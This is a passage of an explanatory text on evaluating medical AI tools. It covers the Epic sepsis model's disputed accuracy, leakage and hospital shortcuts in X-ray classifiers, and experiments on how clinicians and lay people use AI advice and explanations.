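Developers often instead report the AUROC, the ranking score from the kidney study, which doesn't depend on how common an illness is. Suppose two ill patients score 8 and 4, and three healthy patients score 2, 3 and 6. There are six ways to pair an ill patient with a healthy one, and the ill patient scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. But a hospital has to pick one threshold, and if it picks 5, this model catches one of the two ill patients and raises one false alarm. The hospital therefore can't work out from a high AUROC how many of its alarms will be false.

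### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic medical records, built a model that calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

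In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported that it covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.63. Lobentanzer's *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, and adds that the model caught only 33% of the patients with sepsis at the alert threshold. It raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* puts the positive predictive value at 12%, so staff would have to assess eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Per 1,000 hospitalisations, the model would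 raise alerts in 180, of which about 22 would involve sepsis, and would miss nearly 50 other cases.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital does before launch. It also said their threshold was low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses would need a higher one. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also reduce sensitivity, which was already only 33%. The AUROC would stay at 0.63 because it covers every threshold.

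Epic also argued, more convincingly, that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That would be a benefit, but the model raised alerts in about 6,900 hospitalisations, or roughly 38 for each such patient.

Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, although results varied greatly between sites. It also notes that Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 was a confidence interval from three sites, given without a single best estimate.

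One reason for the gap is that Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic's developers used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset of each to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. This label is a proxy for sepsis itself. A model trained on it learns to predict which patients doctors will recognise and bill for, and doctors sometimes miss sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside study that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The choice of label may therefore explain much of the gap, although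 that study's patients were different too.

The other reason is leakage. The clues in Epic's case were genuine medical information, unlike the patient ID numbers that Ribeiro and colleagues mentioned, but they arrived too late. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics. These orders go into the record, which is used to calculate the patient's score, and the score rises. A test on the whole hospital stay counts this as a correct warning, even though the doctor no longer needs it.

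A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults measured how much this matters. The researchers calculated the AUROC three times from scores the model had produced in routine use, each time discarding more of the late predictions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the results as percentages.

| Predictions counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
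| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Part of this fall would probably occur even without leakage, because patients look less ill the earlier they are examined. The researchers say only that they suspect the data encode doctors' suspicions. Whatever the cause, the last figure is close to what guessing would achieve, and it comes from the period when a warning would be most useful.

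### The second version, and differences between hospitals

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Each hospital retrains it on its own records, and it learns from Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires organ damage around the time of a suspected infection, instead of from billing codes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, counting only predictions made before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

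| Range across four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| PPV with sensitivity set at 60% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better at every site on the same patients, so differences between patients can't explain the improvement. Its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers discarded predictions made after clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. But most alerts were still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours.

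Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The AUROC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. The patients and scores were the same in each case, so the differences come entirely from how sepsis was defined.

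There are two reasons to be cautious about the AUROC of 0.89. First, it dropped to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order, so late clues may still play some part. Second, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of these patients were easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

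Neither study measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues found only one study of the Epic model that suggests patients might do better. The odds of dying from sepsis at one hospital fell by 44% after it introduced alerts. But that study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who were paying more attention to sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

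The four health systems also illustrate dataset shift. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need to set the alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss many more cases than Emory does. These differences remained even though each site had tuned the model to its own patients.

Wong and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls partly because specialist centres treat more complicated patients, who more often develop sepsis after admission, when it is harder to predict. They also suggest that laboratory speed matters, because the second version gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases occurred in that period, compared with 10% at Emory. The inputs can also change for reasons unrelated to patients, as with the image format that ruined the kidney model's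 silent run or the photographs that a screening tool in Thai clinics could not read.

### Shortcuts that identify the hospital

If hospitals differ this much, a model can rely on the differences, as the husky classifier relied on snow. Zech and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from those two sites and 0.815 on images from a third, the Indiana University network.

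The network's AUROC was 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score was higher because of the pairs that AUROC compares, each made up of one ill and one healthy patient. Pneumonia was about thirty times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH, so roughly three-quarters of the pairs in the combined set matched an ill Mount Sinai patient with a healthy NIH one. A model can rank such a pair correctly by recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, ignoring the X-rays, the AUROC was 0.861.

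A network can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. One trained to do this correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It used the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

To show that the pneumonia networks used this information, the researchers built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

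| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| NIH 9.9%, Mount Sinai 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more useful the shortcut was at the two training hospitals, the better the network did there and the worse it did elsewhere. This is the best evidence in the study, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and kept everything else the same. The Indiana figures are less precise, since that collection contained only 39 images with pneumonia. Models trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at their own hospital, so the drop isn't inevitable.

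Training and using a model at the same hospital does not remove the problem. A network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images by hand.

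Some shortcuts would even pass external validation. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, which shows up on later X-rays. Zech and colleagues point out that a network that relies on the tube could do well at hospitals everywhere and still miss a collapsed lung in a new emergency patient who doesn't have a tube yet.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

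Using a hospital marker raises a model's held-out score, so a new copy trained on the same data will probably have the same fault. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a different problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may work in different ways, and developers can't use the score to choose between them.

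Suppose every pneumonia case in a collection shows both a cloudy patch and blurred ribs, because the sickest patients couldn't hold still. A model that detects the patch and a model that detects the blur get the same score. Neural network training starts from random numbers, which may determine which model the developers get. In a clinic where patients hold still, only the model that detects the patch works.

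D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random numbers at the start of the final stage of training. They then tested the copies on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The ten AUROCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, even after accounting for the new camera's smaller sample of 287 images (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had predicted risks that matched the true risks almost equally well for each familiar camera, but they behaved quite differently on the new one.

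The same team found a larger effect with ordinary photographs. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, which averaged 75.9% on the usual test with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Dataset shift lowered every copy's score, and underspecification accounts for the wider spread. A copy's score on the usual test was also a poor predictor of its score on the altered pictures.

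These tests all used stored images, so they are only indirect evidence about models in use. They still matter to a hospital because a supplier could retrain a tool on the same data, report an unchanged score and deliver a version that performs worse on images from the hospital's camera.

### Missing outcomes

Testers can score a model only on people whose outcomes they know, and who those people are often depends on an earlier decision. A bank learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases them. If judges release young defendants mainly when a parent comes to court and promises to supervise them, the records will show that young defendants usually return. A model that uses their ages but has no data about the parents will then underestimate the risk for the young defendants whom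 judges detained. Testing it on more released defendants would not reveal the error.

The sepsis studies have a similar problem. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected when doctors order cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated is counted as not having had it. Wong and colleagues list this among the limitations of their validation. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and doctors treat 80 of them. If the model flags 60 of the treated patients and 10 of the untreated ones, its true sensitivity is 70%, but the sensitivity calculated from the records is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The 10 alerts about untreated patients, which could have helped most, are counted as false alarms.

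### How a useful tool can lower its own score

Once clinicians act on a model's warnings, they change the outcomes that people later use to judge it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without early treatment. A model flags 80 of them, along with 100 patients who would have been fine. Clinicians treat everyone it flags and prevent 60 of the 80 deteriorations.

| | Before doctors see the alerts | After they act on them |
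|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 40 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Measured PPV | 44% | 11% |

The model hasn't changed, and its use has spared 60 patients, but its measured performance has fallen sharply. A hospital that judged it by these figures might switch it off. Retraining it on the new records could be worse. In those records, most patients with the warning signs recover after treatment, so a model trained without data on the treatment would learn that the signs are harmless.

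The bias can also raise measured accuracy, as with the doctor who copies the program's "pneumonia" into the file. If a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics because of a false alarm, those orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. The effect was probably small, because they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the second version went live, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients and couldn't turn them off.

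## Can people tell when the tool is wrong?

A tool that loses accuracy after release does less harm if its users notice the new errors and override them. To test whether users do this, researchers can run controlled experiments in which they know the right answers and choose when the tool gives bad advice.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together did. The experiments used different scores, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If doctors average 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and doctors with an AI average 84%, *g* is about 0.4.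 Values near 0.2 count as small and values near 0.5 as medium.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
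| The same, AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The results differed between decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks, where they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. In creation tasks, the team did better than either would have done alone. That gain could be due to chance, since only 34 results came from such tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks suit a team because the person can supply the idea and let the AI fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers.

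Whether the person or the AI is better alone matters even more. Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from one set of experiments, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. For every 100 cases, people corrected 17 more of the AI's answers than they spoiled with the birds, but spoiled 4 more than they corrected with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, people would be worst at catching a tool's errors on the tasks where they most need its help.

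These averages are a poor guide to how any particular tool will do. About 98% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, and the researchers could explain only some of it. They also compared each team with whichever partner, the person or the AI, did better alone, but a hospital has to choose before it knows which that will be. The experiments were done before most people worked with large language models. The 2026 study of legal review described earlier generally found that people and AI did better together than either did alone.

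### How advice changes a decision

People may accept bad advice partly because of anchoring, which means they start from a suggested answer and adjust too little. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients described on a screen. Seeing an AI's suggested doses changed their prescriptions significantly, but seeing what other doctors had prescribed did not. This influence is harmful only if people move as far towards bad advice as towards good advice.

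*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is a commentary by researchers who ran an experiment with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. The participants reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations pointing out relevant vital signs, or with both.

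The researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other patients. Compared with working without AI, nurses did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Suppose a nurse without AI gives emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients an average of 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 110% decline changes it to −0.3, which means the nurse is slightly more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies.

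The AI struggled with some routine cases that nurses handled easily on their own. When its prediction was misleading, nurses got these cases wrong too, even though they still had the information they needed. In follow-up analyses, they could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the AI changed how nurses thought about the patients, and that the nurses had not simply stopped trying. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, which fits this view because they gave no prediction to copy. But nearly all the participants were students, and the percentages describe the AI's best and worst predictions, so they do not measure the tool's effect over an ordinary shift.

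*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether experience protects doctors from a tool's errors when they can see how their patients fare. In two experiments, 223 people who said they were physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients "highly sensitive" to a new drug and 30 "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned at once whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

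| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Physicians gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Physicians gave the drug to "lowly sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive" (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
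| True effectiveness | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the labels look correct. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the other group. They left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how often such patients recovered without the drug.

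The physicians' mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse. About 70% of the patients in each group recovered whether or not the physicians treated them. The physicians left about 19 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, and around 13 of those would have recovered, which is good evidence that patients did not need the drug. Yet the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for that group at 47 out of 100.

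Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that believing the labels may have been reasonable. Nobody told the physicians whether the AI had been validated, they had no other knowledge of the disease, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The experiments also had no group that saw patients without labels, or with labels from a human expert. An earlier version with members of the public found the same pattern without describing the labels as coming from an AI, so the problem may lie with labels in general. The ratings are still worrying, because the physicians were judging a drug they had just watched fail.

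Bad advice can also be useful if it makes a doctor think again. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that recommends how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give patients with sepsis. On the records of 6,928 past patients, its recommendations looked better than the treatments doctors had chosen. This advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as those where patients had abnormal results in several organ systems.

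The researchers then gave complex written cases to 228 US critical care physicians. A panel of five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice.

| Advice | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
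|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation was poor advice, but the physicians who saw it did much better than the recommendation itself. They were also significantly more likely to choose an optimal treatment than those who saw a list of options to avoid (p = 0.002). One might expect the opposite, since a list leaves doctors more freedom to use their own judgment. None of the three groups did significantly better than unaided physicians, though the single-recommendation group came close to significance (p = 0.077).

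These physicians over-relied on the advice to some extent. They chose the AI's exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was about as large for bad recommendations as for good ones. But when the recommendation was bad, many chose a neighbouring plan, with a little more or less fluid or medication, and these plans were optimal far more often than plans further from the recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". They think that disagreeing with a recommendation made physicians reassess the patient. One physician wrote of feeling that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

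The evidence for adaptation is suggestive. The rise in neighbouring plans after bad advice, from 25.5% to 38.8%, was not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.09). A physician who ignored the AI and reasoned well would also have chosen a neighbouring plan if the best plan was next to the AI's. Only seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder. Still, the AI was worse than the physicians at these cases, and the meta-analysis found that teams tend to do well when the human is better than the AI.

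People can also give up on a tool too readily after seeing it make mistakes, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had online workers judge reviews with an AI's help and told them after each answer whether they were right. The book reviews that the AI got wrong were mostly ones that people found easy. Workers on this task were the most likely to say they had ignored the AI, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that its obvious mistakes had put them off. But the AI was also less useful to them, because it got fewer of the difficult reviews right.

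The kind of mistake also seems to affect how much people trust a tool. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked 11 people to think aloud while using an AI that assessed the fat content of meals. Participants lost little trust in the AI when a mistake seemed reasonable for an AI, but much more when it seemed inconsistent with the AI's other answers, such as failing to recognise a dessert after recognising several others.

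The book reviewers and Vinas's physicians both learned the outcome of every case, but their tasks differed. A reader can see that a plainly hostile review is negative, and so can spot the error from a single case. Vinas's physicians could have discovered that the labels were wrong only by comparing recovery rates between many treated and untreated patients. People can also find many of the faults described in the previous section, such as a model underestimating the risk for one group of patients, only by comparing many cases.

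### Do explanations help people decide?

Bansal and colleagues, including Ribeiro, tested whether explanations help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. The 2016 experiments had not tested this. For the reviews, the team used LIME to highlight the words that most influenced the AI.

Several studies have reported that AI explanations made people more accurate, but in nearly all of them the AI was much better than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone, the AI scored 87%, and people working with the AI scored 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that persuades people to agree with it more often will raise their score, even if it persuades them equally well when the AI is wrong.

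Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews, and on 65% of the 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and others also saw an explanation. Each condition had about 100 people.

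On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but no kind of explanation helped significantly more than showing just the answer and confidence. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The exception was the book reviews, where accuracy improved by about 5% when the AI was wrong.

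To see whether better explanations would help, the researchers also tried some written by a person, but these brought no significant gain. They then designed an "adaptive" version that also showed the evidence for the other answer whenever the AI was less confident. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. This may be because the AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews where it was less confident, so people who disagreed with it more often without knowing which ones it had got wrong would lose more correct answers than they gained.

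Buçinca and colleagues got a more favourable result. They showed people photographs of 24 meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. People scored 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% when it also gave explanations. The researchers repeated the experiment and found the same main effects. The comparison differs from Bansal's because people who saw only recommendations did not see how confident the AI was. That group also had only 19 people, compared with 65 who saw explanations. Even with explanations, people did no better than if they had always followed the AI.

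Their other finding concerns how developers choose between explanations. The AI's explanations were either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In a separate experiment, 183 people used these explanations to predict what the AI would answer. Researchers often substitute a task like this, called a proxy task, for a study of real decisions because it is easier to run.

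| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust out of 5, predicting the AI's answer | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust out of 5, making their own decisions | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted it more when it showed similar meals, while people who made their own decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients. But this second group caught more of the AI's errors when it showed similar meals, so a developer who asked them which version they trusted would have chosen the one that left more errors uncorrected. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the lists took more effort to check, so people accepted the recommendation instead. The intensive care doctors were no better at judging the value of explanations, as their ratings of usefulness did not correlate with whether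 the explanations had changed their prescriptions.

Both experiments used online workers, but doctors might make better use of an explanation in their own field. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan article by Malcom and Smith, describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, the experiment ran from April 2022 to January 2023 in 13 US states, and the clinicians viewed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used.

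The clinicians' accuracy without AI was about 73%. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. The researchers also deliberately built biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even when they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The loss from a biased model was almost four times the gain from an accurate one without explanations, so biased advice on about one case in five would cancel the benefit.

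This flaw was similar to relying on the snow behind the wolves, but much harder to recognise. A clinician who sees a bright patch over a bone has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that the model is using age in place of signs of disease. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it communicates.

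A study of brain scans found the same small effect of explanations. Thirty-five neurosurgeons scored 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when a heat map was added, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. The review that reports this result, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant effect of explanations across their 106 experiments. Explanations may still help in particular designs, as the similar meals did, but there is little reason to expect adding one to help people catch errors.

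### Can explanations reveal an unknown shortcut?

Explanations might still help developers check a model before release, as they were meant to in the newsgroup and husky experiments. People in those experiments looked at cases that contained the shortcut, such as pictures with snow. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considers a harder situation, in which the inspector does not know which shortcut to look for and may not have a picture that contains it.

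The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves. In one test, they trained a model to estimate age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital tag onto every training image of a child before puberty. The model then put other patients in that age group too if the tag was added to their X-rays. The researchers compared explanations of this model with explanations of a sound one. They tried several methods that highlight parts of an image, though not LIME, and two other kinds of explanation. One tests whether a model uses a concept the inspector has named, and the other lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

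The highlighting methods pointed to the tag when the image contained it, but when there was no tag, the explanations gave no clear sign of a problem with the model. This is a serious limitation because an inspector who has not thought of the tag has no reason to pick out tagged images. The methods also often highlighted the tag when the model did not rely on it, which would lead an inspector to reject a sound model. If the shortcut was a blurred background, the methods could not reliably detect it even when the researchers knew it was there.

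The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median answers of participants the researchers had not warned about possible shortcuts.

| Explanation | Sound model | Model using a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
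| None | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted image | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked, since people did not clearly reject the faulty model. This is a little harsh on the first two kinds, which lowered the faulty model's rating by a point without changing the sound model's. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and a company eager to release a product might release it anyway. Only the group that knew about the possible shortcuts and saw the test of named concepts had a median below 3, giving the faulty model a 2.

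*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this pessimism, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It also proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on the same scale. Even going by Adebayo's results, an explanation is useful to someone who already suspects a particular fault and has images that contain it. For example, a hospital that knows its wards use different scanners could check whether a model relies on which scanner took an image.

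### What helps people catch errors

Making people decide before they see the AI's advice has some of the best results. Green and Chen, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, compared several ways of presenting an AI's recommendations and found that people did best when they had to make a preliminary decision first. If their answer then differs from the AI's, they have to think about why. Asking people to think aloud may work similarly. The 11 people Buçinca and colleagues asked to think aloud made real decisions, but their preferences resembled those of people in the proxy task, who had to study the explanations.

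Making people give their own answer before they see the AI's takes time and effort. A doctor who must judge every scan first cannot use the AI to read scans faster. Buçinca and colleagues note that people avoid mental effort even in medical diagnosis, so busy staff might enter a careless first answer just to reach the advice. They also note that methods that force people to think do not always work.

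Most experimenters already ask people to decide before seeing the tool's recommendation, so that they can measure reliance. According to Vinas and colleagues, real systems more commonly give the recommendation first, so the experiments may underestimate how often people follow bad advice at work.

A warning takes much less effort, and it can help people notice an AI's errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, with advice from an AI that was wrong about images with a 40/60 split. In the first phase, people who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of these images, compared with 20% for those who had read that the AI was 80% correct and 13% for those who had read that it was 20% wrong. The two statements are equivalent, but the second draws attention to the errors. The warning did not appear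 to make people reject correct advice.

However, this task was easy to check. The cells were visible, and people made almost no mistakes on samples with a clearer majority. People who are warned know that some of the advice is wrong but not which advice, so a warning should help most when they can find the answer themselves, which a physician treating a complex case of sepsis often cannot do.

Showing the AI's confidence points people to particular cases where it may be wrong. In Bansal's experiments, this was enough for people and the AI to do better together than either did alone. But the raw confidence scores were unreliable, and the researchers had to correct them using cases with known answers. A hospital whose patients or equipment differ from those in the developer's data might need to repeat that correction. Across the experiments in the meta-analysis, showing confidence made no significant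 difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a larger change, dividing the work in advance so that the AI does only the parts at which it is clearly better than people. Only three of their 106 experiments tried this. The average result was slightly positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be negative. People would not have to judge each piece of advice, but someone would still have to check the AI's share of the work to catch its errors.

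## Do chatbots that pass expert exams help people who are not experts?

In the experiments described so far, the tool usually received the whole case from a scan or a patient's record, and the person only had to judge its answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pain has to describe it first. The tool's accuracy, *a*, then depends partly on what the user types, so it can fall even if the model and the illness stay the same.

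Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language. These models pass medical licensing exams, and many people already consult them. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of health chatbots, cites a survey in which 41% of people who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other professional.

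### A trial with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), researchers led by the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help the public with this decision. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill in everyday life, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The scenarios included irrelevant details about diet, lifestyle and medical history, because real patients have to work out which facts matter. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions each patient might have, and the researchers combined their lists.

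The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and gave each of them up to two scenarios. They randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 answers. Participants chose a course of action and named all the conditions they considered relevant. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. They also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models.

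| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
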